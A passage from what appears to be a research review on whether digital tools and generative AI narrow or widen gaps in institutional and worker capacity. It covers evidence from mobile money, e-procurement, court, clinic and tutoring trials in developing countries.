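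*Free or fair elections?* (2020) reaches less optimistic conclusions. It confirms that the machines helped less educated voters and stopped officials from adding votes during the count. But voter registration grew more in municipalities with machines, which suggests that some fraud had shifted to people voting more than once. Fujiwara found no jump in registration at the cutoff, though the margin of error was about five points either way, so some fraud could have gone undetected. International IDEA credits fingerprint checks, introduced later, with stopping people from voting twice. The 2020 study also finds that giving low-income voters more say does not necessarily raise public spending. Both studies could be right, since health care can take a larger share of a budget that isn't growing.

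### Mobile money in Kenya

M-PESA, launched in 2007, lets Kenyans store money on a phone and send it by text message. By 2016, 96 percent of households used it, and 110,000 agents took deposits and paid out cash in a country with 2,700 cash machines. Comparing users with non-users would not reveal its effect, because hardly any non-users were left and the early users were probably already better off.

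Suri and Jack (2016), in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, instead compared households by how many agents opened within a kilometre of them between 2008 and 2010. They argue that agents' locations had little to do with how well off local people already were, since food consumption before the launch did not predict where agents opened. They left out agents who opened later, when companies may have been choosing locations more strategically.

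Among households headed by women, those that gained six nearby M-PESA agents consumed 18.5 percent more per person in 2014 than those that gained none, and extreme poverty was 9 percentage points lower. The effect on consumption was less than a third as large for households headed by men. When Suri and Jack measured the change in consumption since 2008, only households headed by women had gained. This comparison removes any differences that existed in 2008, but also any effect M-PESA had in its first year.

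The study's most quoted result, that M-PESA lifted 194,000 households out of extreme poverty, comes from extrapolating these estimates to the whole country. The figure is fairly rough because the researchers had dropped Nairobi from the survey and lost track of 35 percent of the other households by 2014.

M-PESA bypassed the banks, and households headed by women still gained more after Suri and Jack controlled for education, wealth and bank accounts. When households are compared, that looks like substitution. But the study can't show whether such a service needs a strong state or a strong company behind it, because every household had the same government and access to the same M-PESA service. By the end of 2015, 93 countries had mobile money services, but only 134 million of the 411 million registered accounts had been active in the previous 90 days.

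### Public contracts in India and Indonesia

Officials who control the paperwork for a public contract can often control who wins it. In a sample of 188 road contracts in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, officials compared no prices for 95 percent of the contracts, because only one firm had bid or they had disqualified the rest on technical grounds. Electronic procurement lets any firm get the documents online. India's system also hides bidders' names and prices until officials have decided which firms are technically qualified.

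In *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?*, Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues (2016) studied the spread of electronic procurement through India's rural road programme and Indonesia's Ministry of Public Works. Comparing places with and without it would have been misleading, because the early adopters might have built better roads anyway. Andhra Pradesh, one of India's technological leaders, adopted it first, and Indonesia began in Java before moving on to its most developed provinces elsewhere.

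The researchers therefore compared changes, a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of good roads rises from 70 to 85 percent in a state that adopts the system and from 60 to 68 percent in states that still use paper. The adopting state ends up 17 points ahead, but it was already 10 points ahead, so the estimated effect is 7 points. This method works only if the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace. To check, the researchers tested whether early changes in contract values predicted when a region would adopt the system, and found that they did not. The researchers had no similar test for road quality.

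Prices did not fall detectably, and in India the study rules out savings of more than about 3 percent. Quality seems to have improved. In India, the share of finished roads that inspectors rated satisfactory rose by 12 percentage points from 83 percent, but there was no clear change among the much larger number of roads still under construction. In Indonesia, the share of construction projects that finished late fell by 16 percentage points from about 95 percent, though this estimate is slightly less than twice its standard error.

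Much of the improvement in Indian roads came from contracts going to better firms, often from outside the district. The number of bids did not rise. The software apparently made it harder to shut out good firms, and it didn't require officials to become more honest or skilled. But only nine of the 27 Indian states and territories in the study had adopted the system by August 2009, and the results describe the ones that managed to do so.

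### How often projects fail

Like trials, natural experiments leave out the systems that nobody ever got working. For those, the main evidence is project records.

The most familiar failure rates come from Heeks (2003). *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* used survey data to estimate that 35 percent of e-government projects in developing countries were total failures, 50 percent were partial failures and 15 percent were successes. According to the definitions quoted in *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014), a total failure was never put into use or was abandoned immediately. A partial failure missed its main goals or had significant undesirable outcomes. In a success, most of the groups involved got what they mainly wanted.

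Several other estimates seem to agree. *Learning from Failure*, a review of e-government, cites a 2003 estimate by the United Nations and a 2004 estimate by a World Bank specialist. According to Córdova and Peixoto in *Digital government in developing countries*, the Bank's *World Development Report 2016*, on digital technology, put the success rate below 20 percent.

| Estimate | Failures | Successes |
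|---|---|---|
| Heeks, 2003 | 85% (35% total, 50% partial) | 15% |
| United Nations, 2003 | Over 60% | Not given |
| World Bank specialist, 2004 | 85% (35% of them or of all projects total) | Not given |
| *World Development Report 2016* | Not given | Under 20% |

The World Bank specialist's figures match Heeks's so closely that they are probably the same estimate, repeated without its source, so their agreement probably adds little evidence. Surveys also cover only the projects that people remember and are willing to describe, and their findings depend on who judges the results.

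The definition of partial failure is broad. Bihar's payment reform, one of the best-documented successes in this field, could count as a partial failure because it delayed workers' wages. A common later version of the definition counts projects that ran over budget or missed their deadlines. Ordinary construction also does badly by that standard. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues found that 77 percent of India's rural road contracts, most of them arranged on paper, finished late.

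Even a reliable failure rate would not by itself favour amplification or substitution, because government computer projects often fail in rich countries too. To show amplification, researchers would have to find that projects of the same kind fail more often where capacity is lower, and that the surviving systems there don't help enough to make up for it. Córdova and Peixoto, who have worked on such projects, report a personal impression that some do much better than others in countries similarly short of money and staff. This fits Heeks's view that failure depends on how poorly a project's design fits the office it is meant for.

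Newer reviews have not replaced these rates. Mtebe, Kissaka and a co-author searched the literature on failed e-government projects and listed 18 causal factors with 181 root causes. *Success and failure of ICT for economic development (ICT4EcD) projects* (2025) also examines which factors matter, not how often projects fail. Lists of causes drawn only from failures can mislead, because poor training, for example, may be just as common among projects that worked. A sound failure rate would require a complete list of the projects that a set of governments began in a given year and a single definition of success for all of them. The 2003 and 2016 figures suggest that failure is common, but they are too imprecise to show whether it has become rarer.

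### Arrival and use

Technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they used to. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 technologies spread across countries over two centuries, separating how late each technology arrived in a country from how intensively people there used it. A country's first tractor marks the technology's arrival, for example, and the number of tractors per farm worker roughly measures intensity. Comin and Mestieri found that the delays had shrunk but the gap in intensity between countries had widened. In their model, late arrival explains much of the growth in income gaps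 in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity explain the growth in the twentieth.

The ChatGPT figure may show the same thing. About three quarters of the world's people live in middle-income countries, so if they produce half the traffic, they use ChatGPT about a third as much per person as everyone else.

The World Bank describes AI as both a complement to institutional capacity and a substitute for it. It argues that AI works best where electricity, schools, institutions and data in local languages are good, and will be slow to raise productivity without them. It also expects cheap AI tools to supply expertise where experts are scarce, and points to weather forecasts that already help farmers who have no adviser nearby. Both claims can be true if the tools that supply expertise depend less on these conditions than other AI tools do, but comparing adoption rates between countries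 can't establish that.

### Why a correlation is not amplification

Countries with strong institutions usually have more digital government and better public services. This correlation doesn't show that the technology works better there, because strong institutions would provide better services even without computers.

The correlation can appear even when AI does not amplify capacity. With the two imaginary benefit agencies, the tool that guarantees a floor helps only the weaker one, but the stronger one still finishes ahead, 80 to 60. Anyone who saw only those final scores could easily credit the tool with the stronger agency's lead. In the equation for the interaction test, the correlation can come entirely from *b*, the advantage that capacity gives without the tool, while amplification depends on *e*.

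Wealth makes the problem worse because it pays for good computers, officials and roads. Causation can also run backwards if a working tax system gives a government the money to hire better staff. Stronger states usually adopt first, so they have also had more time to learn. The widening gap in technology use that Comin and Mestieri found has the same weakness. Poor countries may use technology less because their institutions get less out of it, or because they can't afford more of it.

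Some studies of firms come closer to a real test because they compare the same technology under different managers. *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, found that American multinationals operating in Europe got more productivity out of their computers than other multinationals there did. The American owners might have had better sites, so the study also looked at takeovers. Establishments got more productivity out of their computers after an American multinational bought them, but not after another multinational did. The study traced most of the American advantage to tougher practices for promoting, rewarding and dismissing staff.

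This is amplification in the strict sense, because the return on the technology differs. American firms chose which establishments to take over, however, and may have picked those about to improve. The comparison with other foreign buyers reduces that worry but does not remove it. All of these businesses also belonged to multinational companies in Europe, with reliable power and educated staff. The study therefore shows that good managers get more out of computers when these basic complements are already in place. It includes no one in the position of the Brazilian voter who could not write a candidate's name.

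## Experiments on whether AI narrows gaps between people

AI might strengthen a weak institution by improving the work of its weakest staff. Earlier waves of office computing mostly helped workers who were already skilled or educated. Generative AI could help less skilled workers more because it supplies some of the expertise itself. Experiments with models ranging from OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4.1 (2025) have found both patterns.

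### Where the gap narrowed

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. An assistant built on GPT-3 read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it mainly between autumn 2020 and the following winter. Managers decided who got it first, so the study was a difference-in-differences comparison with agents who did not yet have the tool, not a randomised trial.

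Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more, while the most skilled fifth did not speed up significantly. Agents in their first month gained most, and those with over a year's experience gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The gap narrowed by either measure, so this is a case of substitution.

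The assistant's training explains much of this pattern. The supplier trained it on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those handled by the best agents. Its suggestions passed on those agents' habits to novices but mostly repeated what the best agents already did. The best agents' customers were slightly less satisfied and had slightly fewer problems solved, perhaps because accepting a suggestion was easier than thinking of a better reply. Novices also seem to have learned from the assistant. When it was unavailable because of software failures, agents who had used it for a few months still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, although such failures were rare and the estimates are noisy.

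Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, studied people with much more varied schooling. Their randomised trial, run online in Argentina from September to November 2025, had 1,174 participants aged 25 to 45. Each used a report with text, a figure and a table to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria. About half got a GPT-4.1-based assistant that already had the report. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. The table gives average scores, in standard deviations above the less educated participants who had no AI.

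| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Task, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Follow-up, no AI earlier | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Follow-up, AI earlier | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The AI assistant closed three quarters of the gap between more and less educated participants on the task. A ceiling on the scores may account for a little of this, since 21 percent of the more educated participants with AI scored near the maximum, compared with 13 percent of the less educated. In the follow-up, less educated participants kept a small gain, but the narrowing of the gap in that test could easily be due to chance. Most of the narrowing therefore lasted only while people had the tool. The follow-up came immediately after the task, so it can't show whether anyone learned something lasting.

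People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote equally good answers whether they spent a long or a short time on the task, but those who had spent longer did much better in the follow-up. The researchers didn't assign how long people spent, so those who spent longer may have been more capable to begin with.

Cruces and colleagues describe several other experiments in which weaker workers gained most. In Noy and Zhang's experiment with 444 professionals, ChatGPT helped people write better and faster, and those who had written worst without it improved most. In another, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants used GPT-4 on tasks within its abilities. The weaker half improved by about 43 percent and the stronger half by 17 percent.

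### Where the gap widened

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya, run from May to November 2023. About half could ask a GPT-4-based assistant business questions over WhatsApp. The researchers had instructed it to give advice suited to small Kenyan firms. The control group got a business guide, which hardly anyone used. The researchers surveyed all the owners about their profits and revenues three times before introducing the assistant and four times in the two months afterwards.

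The average effect was indistinguishable from zero. But in the version later published in a journal, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made owners whose businesses were below the median at baseline do nearly 10 percent worse, and it may have made those above the median do over 15 percent better. In the online appendix by Otis and colleagues, the loss and the difference between the groups remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the gain does not.

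Suppose one owner earns 150 a month and another 50. A gain of 15 percent and a loss of 10 percent would bring them to 172.5 and 45. The absolute gap would grow from 100 to 127.5, and the ratio from 3 to 3.8. Even if the stronger owner's true gain were zero, the ratio would rise to 3.3. The weaker owner ends up worse off, like agency B with the tool that needs a minimum capacity.

High and low performers sent the assistant similar numbers of messages on similar topics and received similar advice. When Otis and colleagues trained a program to guess from the messages whether an owner was a high or low performer, it did no better than chance. The groups differed in which advice they acted on. Among low performers, 39 percent of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage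 points. High performers more often described changes that suited their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé or finding another source of power during blackouts.

Generic advice, such as cutting prices, can easily harm a business. A shopkeeper who buys an item for 80 and sells it for 100 makes 20 on each sale. Cutting the price by 10 percent halves that profit, so the shop has to sell twice as many to earn the same amount. A chatbot can't predict whether enough new customers will come unless the owner knows the local market and describes it.

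The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the gap widened. It comes from an exploratory analysis of the owners' own descriptions, and the lottery did not decide which advice they followed. A February 2024 draft by Otis and colleagues instead attributed the losses to low performers asking about harder problems. Two months may also be too short for advertising to pay off. Just over half of the owners had finished college, so they were not an especially disadvantaged group. The trial shows a gap widening between better and worse businesses, but it doesn't test the educational gap that narrowed in Argentina.

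### Skill with the tool itself

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested whether grades and existing knowledge determine who benefits. They recruited 179 Texas A&M University students, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except tools like it. The ChatGPT group averaged 56 percent on the final exam, compared with 48 percent for the others.

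Skill at getting useful answers from ChatGPT and checking them predicted who gained more from using it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Beginners gained most only if they had that skill. An extra hour a day did not help, but a roadmap of topics to study raised beginners' average score from 38 to 45 percent and narrowed the spread, apparently helping the least skilled users most.

The study is small for such detailed comparisons, and Gelman's arithmetic implies that it could easily miss a real difference between students with high and low grades. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine from the group with it, and the analysis covers only those who finished. Anand and Idan describe the crucial skill as self-assessed in one place and as inferred from behaviour in another, so it isn't clear what they measured. The results for the roadmap are only weakly significant.

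### Vetted output and user selection

The results may be mixed because AI narrows gaps when its output is reliable or has been vetted, and widens them when users must choose among open-ended suggestions. Otis and colleagues make a similar argument in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) calls the work of separating good AI output from bad the "judgement burden". This burden falls hardest on weaker users, because they know least about the subject.

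Dang and Nguyen studied a first-year economics course at a British university in 2024–25. For one half of the course, the lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to turn the slides and readings into podcasts, questions and study guides. A tutor the students knew spent about half an hour a week checking everything before release, and the materials were labelled as tutor-checked. Marks for that half were 2.3 points out of 50 higher, compared with the other half of the course and the previous year's students. About three quarters of that gain came from the weakest fifth of students.

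However, marks in the half with AI materials rose by only 0.7. The rest of the estimate comes from a fall in marks in the other half, possibly because students moved revision time away from it. The study also can't separate the benefit of checking the materials from the benefit of having extra ones. A cleaner test would randomly assign students to checked or unchecked versions of the same AI materials.

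| Study | Model | Who judged the output | Gap | Fits the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-3, 2020–21 | The supplier favoured good chats in training, then agents chose | Narrowed | Yes |
| Cruces and colleagues | GPT-4.1, 2025 | Participants alone | Narrowed | Yes, if the answers were reliable |
| Otis and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | Owners alone | Widened | Yes |
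| Anand and Idan | Free ChatGPT, published 2026 | Students alone | Unchanged by grades, wider by skill with AI | Partly |
| Dang and Nguyen | NotebookLM, 2024–25 | A tutor, before release | Narrowed | Yes, but other explanations also fit |

Letting users choose which advice to follow does not by itself widen gaps. The customer-support agents followed only 38 percent of the suggestions, and the gap between them still narrowed. Their assistant gave no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic, and they could quickly tell from a customer's next message whether a reply had worked. A Kenyan business owner might wait weeks to learn whether a discount had been a mistake, and by then other things would have changed too.

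In the Argentine experiment, nobody vetted the assistant's answers, but the assistant had the whole report and the task required no outside knowledge. People who relied on it heavily did well with little effort, which suggests that its answers were mostly right. But the explanation is hard to refute if researchers can call the output reliable after seeing the gap narrow. To test it, they would have to rate the quality of the output before looking at who gained.

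Studies of programmers are harder to explain. Cruces and colleagues cite field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, in which an AI coding assistant helped the less experienced most. They also cite a study by Daniotti and colleagues of more than 160,000 developers, in which the gains went mainly to the experienced. The results may differ because the second study was not an experiment. The need to vet AI output doesn't obviously explain the difference, since programmers have to judge suggested code in both settings.

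The explanation also leaves out whether anyone removes bad advice before owners act on it. Suppose good advice raises profits by 20 percent, bad advice cuts them by 30 percent, and an assistant gives equal amounts of each. A weak owner who picks at random loses 5 percent on average, while a strong owner who picks good advice nine times out of ten gains 15 percent. If somebody removes the bad advice first, both gain 20 percent. If the strong owner starts with profits of 150 and the weak owner with 50, the ratio then stays at 3 and the absolute gap grows from 100 to 120.

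So vetting the advice can stop the harm without narrowing the gap. The gap narrows only if strong owners have less to gain, for example because their businesses already do what the advice recommends. The best customer-support agents had less to gain for that reason. Strong performers would be less limited in this way with a tool that gave everyone new ideas, even if the ideas were carefully vetted.

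A more reliable model has much the same effect as vetting. If nine in ten of the assistant's suggestions were good, the owner who picked at random would gain 15 percent. The Kenyan trial is therefore good evidence about GPT-4's advice in 2023, but a model that asked about margins and customers before recommending a discount might reduce or eliminate the losses.

Researchers have also tested AI more often under conditions that narrow gaps than under conditions that widen them. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) found that over 70 percent of the experiments it reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, on which novices tended to gain most. The evidence on complex tasks was mixed. Running a weak institution mostly involves complex tasks, with unclear goals and decisions that depend on one another.

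### From workers to institutions

Even where AI narrows the gap between workers, it may not narrow the gap between institutions. Suppose agency A has two clerks who score 60 and 100, and agency B has two who score 10 and 30, so the agencies average 80 and 20. If each agency trains an assistant on its best clerk's work and the other clerk catches up completely, A will average 100 and B 30. The absolute gap between the agencies will have grown from 60 to 70, although the ratio will have fallen from 4 to 3.3.

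If B could use A's assistant and the two agencies handled similar cases, B's clerks might catch up with A's, and AI would be substituting for the capacity B lacks. The customer-support study can't show whether such a transfer works, because it covers a single company and its subcontractors. That company also had millions of recorded chats, measures of which had gone well, and skilled agents for the assistant to imitate. An office with poor records and no skilled staff to imitate could not build the same tool.

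Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys showing that AI adoption is concentrated in larger, younger firms with relatively high productivity. If one institution adopts AI and another does not, the gap between them can widen even as the adopter's own staff become more equal. Cruces and colleagues warn that unequal use within a workplace could also weaken or reverse the levelling they found, because their participants all had the tool on screen and had just seen a tutorial.

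Gains by individual workers may not carry over to the organisation. If clerks draft decisions twice as fast but one manager signs them all, applicants may wait just as long. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that traditional companies often change little as organisations despite such gains. Trials in public services come closer to testing whether a whole office does better.

A gap can also narrow because the best workers get worse. In the customer-support company, top agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though the quality of their work had declined slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the assistant learns from these agents, so later versions might have fewer good ideas to pass on. They found no sign of this during the study, but an institution that lost its best workers' expertise this way would become less capable even as the gap narrowed.

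The Kenyan trial is the only one of these experiments that measures how whole organisations performed, because in a small business the owner's judgement is most of the management. It found amplification rather than substitution. But the businesses were very small, and few had anything like the supervisors, rules or records that might stop a larger organisation from acting on bad advice.

Evidence on new firms shows that gaps between people and gaps between places can move in opposite directions. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) used records of 12.8 million new firms in China and found that more people started businesses after the release of ChatGPT. The whole increase came from small firms and first-time founders, but it was concentrated in regions that already had more people with AI skills. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) likewise found that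 generative AI had led many more people to start ventures alone, without a proportional rise in high-quality ventures.

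## Trials of AI in courts, clinics and classrooms

Researchers have tested generative AI in courts, clinics and schools, where advice that helps one worker may not improve the whole service. Written work usually improved, but it is much less clear whether patients, litigants and pupils were better off.

### An assistant for Pakistan's judges

Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 8 in Brazil and 22 in the European Union. Its trial courts hold about 82 percent of the country's 2.26 million undecided cases. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, describe a trial of JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches a library of about 128,000 judgments and 943 statutes. Its answers have footnotes that link to the passages it found, so judges can check them.

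About half of the country's trial judges volunteered, 1,559 people from 118 district courts. A lottery put them into three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in a judge's work |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

Each course consisted of six evening lectures on Zoom, with homework. Targeted training in the tool itself raised use about fourfold. Forty weeks after getting access, judges who had this training had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for those who took the generic course.

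It also led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where a chatbot is more likely to invent an answer. Across all the judges, about a fifth of prompts still asked the software to do a large part of the judging, such as deciding whether a man accused of smuggling should get bail.

Pakistan publishes court statistics by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who were in the first wave of targeted training, in March and April 2024. They estimate that a district with the median share, 20 percent, resolved 1,848 more cases in 2024 than it would have with no trained judges, or 6.3 percent of the average district's 29,200. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly, from about 19, but this could easily be chance. They count only appeals within the trial courts, because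 higher courts can take years to overturn a decision.

The gain in resolved cases looks too large for how little the judges used the AI. If a fifth of a district's judges accounted for all of it, they each closed about 32 percent more cases. Yet these judges logged in only once or twice a week and reported working about the same hours as the control group.

JudgeGPT may not account for all of the gain. The generic and control groups started in February 2025, after the period covered by the court statistics. The caseload result therefore compares judges who had both the tool and the course with judges who had neither, and it covers a single year. Volunteers got the tool by lottery, but the number of volunteers in each district was not random, and districts with more volunteers may have been improving anyway.

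The statistics are another reason for caution. Pakistan's trial courts resolved 3.3 million cases in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024, a far larger increase than 487 judges could have caused. The researchers' method removes the average rise, but it may not fully remove the larger increases in big districts. Their summary table also lists shares of treated judges as high as 48, although a share can't exceed 1, so either the table or the data contains an error. Still, the estimate stayed positive when they left out each region in turn.

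To see whether speed had harmed quality, the researchers had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the course. It picked the later opinion as better about 59 percent of the time in the targeted group and 42 percent in the control group, but the difference is only weakly significant. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices 71 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. But the trained judges' later opinions contained more AI-written text, which an AI grader might rate higher regardless of quality.

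These results don't show whether JudgeGPT amplified existing capacity or substituted for it. Mehmood and colleagues break them down by judges' age, province, type of case and familiarity with AI, but not by each court's prior performance. Their records go back to 2021, so they could test whether trained judges made more difference in districts where each judge had been closing fewer cases. With 118 districts, such a test would probably detect only a large difference.

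### Two studies of the same Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. In January 2025 Penda gave half of its officers a new version of a tool called AI Consult. As an officer fills in a patient's electronic record, the tool sends the notes and a summary of local guidelines to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer still decides what to do.

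*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the first study of AI Consult, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. OpenAI funded the study and helped with the analysis. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool read the notes from a random sample of visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. But when Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 percent of the AI group's patients and 4.3 percent of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be chance, and the calls reached fewer than 40 percent of patients.

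For the first month, Penda trained the officers and switched the tool on, but did little to encourage its use. Officers often left red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only about 4 percent, which could be due to chance. Penda then chose a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached officers individually, and showed them how their responses to warnings ranked against their peers'. The share of visits that ended with a red warning still showing fell from between 35 and 40 percent to 20 percent, and the reduction in treatment errors reached 13 percent. Penda had also made the software faster in the meantime, so these measures may not explain all of the improvement.

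*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same clinics, run from April to July 2025. In the trial, 52 clinical officers had AI Consult and 51 did not. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included patients returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. A panel of family physicians decided which cases counted as failures without knowing which group the officer belonged to.

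Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2 percent) than in the control group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0 percent). After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimate that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI Consult (an odds ratio of 0.77). The margin of error runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool might have prevented almost half of the failures or slightly increased their number.

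The two figures can point opposite ways because the lottery assigned officers, not patients, and the groups ended up unevenly spread over the clinics. In the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and only 24 saw one without it, while in the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose there are two clinics, and clinic X has sicker patients than clinic Y:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
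|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic Y | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients went to the clinic where failure was more common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion. The adjustment in the Kenyan trial works similarly, and also stops one busy officer with many failures from dominating the result. The adjusted estimate is better than the raw one, but it depends on a statistical model and comes from only 196 failures.

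Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They report that the estimate favoured AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this agreement adds little evidence of a benefit because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest fall in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

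The notes clearly improved. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that the expert panel approved of the recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Officers did not clearly change how they prescribed antibiotics for fever or treated high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

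The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92 percent of the advice in them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel judged the officer's response not clinically justified in 71.6 percent of cases. Unlike the earlier study, this trial added no incentives to use the tool. A better model would not help much here, because most of the advice was already sound and officers seldom followed it fully.

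### Better notes, same care

Physicians who read the notes in the Penda studies could judge only what the officer had written down. Suppose a patient has swollen ankles that the officer doesn't notice. The software also works only from the notes, and suggests changes that make the diagnosis and treatment fit together better. A reviewer reading the same notes will rate the visit more highly, although the patient still has an undiagnosed heart problem.

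Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, designed a study that could detect this. It ran from January to May 2025 in two private clinics run by EHA Clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria. Each of 660 patients first saw a community health extension worker, who typically has a three-year diploma and may be the only provider in a rural public clinic. The health worker wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a large language model and revised it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections provided a further check.

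After seeing the model's advice, health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and their diagnoses for 41 percent, and said in 95 percent of cases that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found at least one error in 64 percent of the original plans, and the share was only about one percentage point lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38 percent, but the number of tests the physicians thought useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. Slightly fewer plans may have had the potential for severe harm.

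Academic physicians, who only read the notes, reviewed the plans of 59 patients and found that the share with an error fell from about 63 percent to 48 percent. The on-site physicians saw no clear improvement for the same patients. These cases are not typical, because the researchers picked patients whose original plans looked dangerous or had changed a lot on the model's advice.

Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The model often prompted health workers to add to these patients' treatment. The academics may have known more about the long-term risks, but the on-site physicians may have known that the patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take the pills. The study can't show which group was right.

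Laboratory results also showed little benefit. The model led health workers to drop 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative and one positive. It also led them to add 27 anaemia tests, which evidently went to the wrong people. Only one of these tests found a case, although about 11 percent of the patients the researchers screened for anaemia had it.

The quality of the advice was part of the problem. Nobody vetted the suggestions, almost four per patient, so the health workers had to filter them. Abaluck and colleagues used another model to sort the suggestions and found that about 53 percent would have moved the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35 percent would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. The health workers followed about 37 percent of the first kind and 34 percent of the second, barely better than chance.

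The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, since the physicians also failed to order tests for most of the patients with anaemia or urinary infections. Some advice that conflicted with their plans may have been good, but the health workers did no better when judged against the test results either. They also knew that a physician would treat every patient, so they may have taken less care than usual.

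The researchers then gave the model the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. Its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that went against the physician's plan. Poor notes therefore explain only some of the bad advice. A more capable model could help more in Kano than at Penda, where most of the advice in the red warnings was already sound.

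### Tutoring by chatbot

School trials have found similar contrasts between how good pupils' work looks and what they have learned. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial of after-school English sessions for secondary pupils in Nigeria. For six weeks, pupils used Microsoft Copilot, running on GPT-4, with guidance from teachers. Those who won a place by lottery scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others on a test covering English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 higher in English alone.

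The estimated gain equals 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, partly because pupils there learn little in an ordinary year. The other pupils had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from that of extra time with a teacher. Pupils at all starting levels benefited, but girls and pupils who had already been doing well gained most. The absolute gap between strong and weak pupils therefore widened, which is amplification by that measure.

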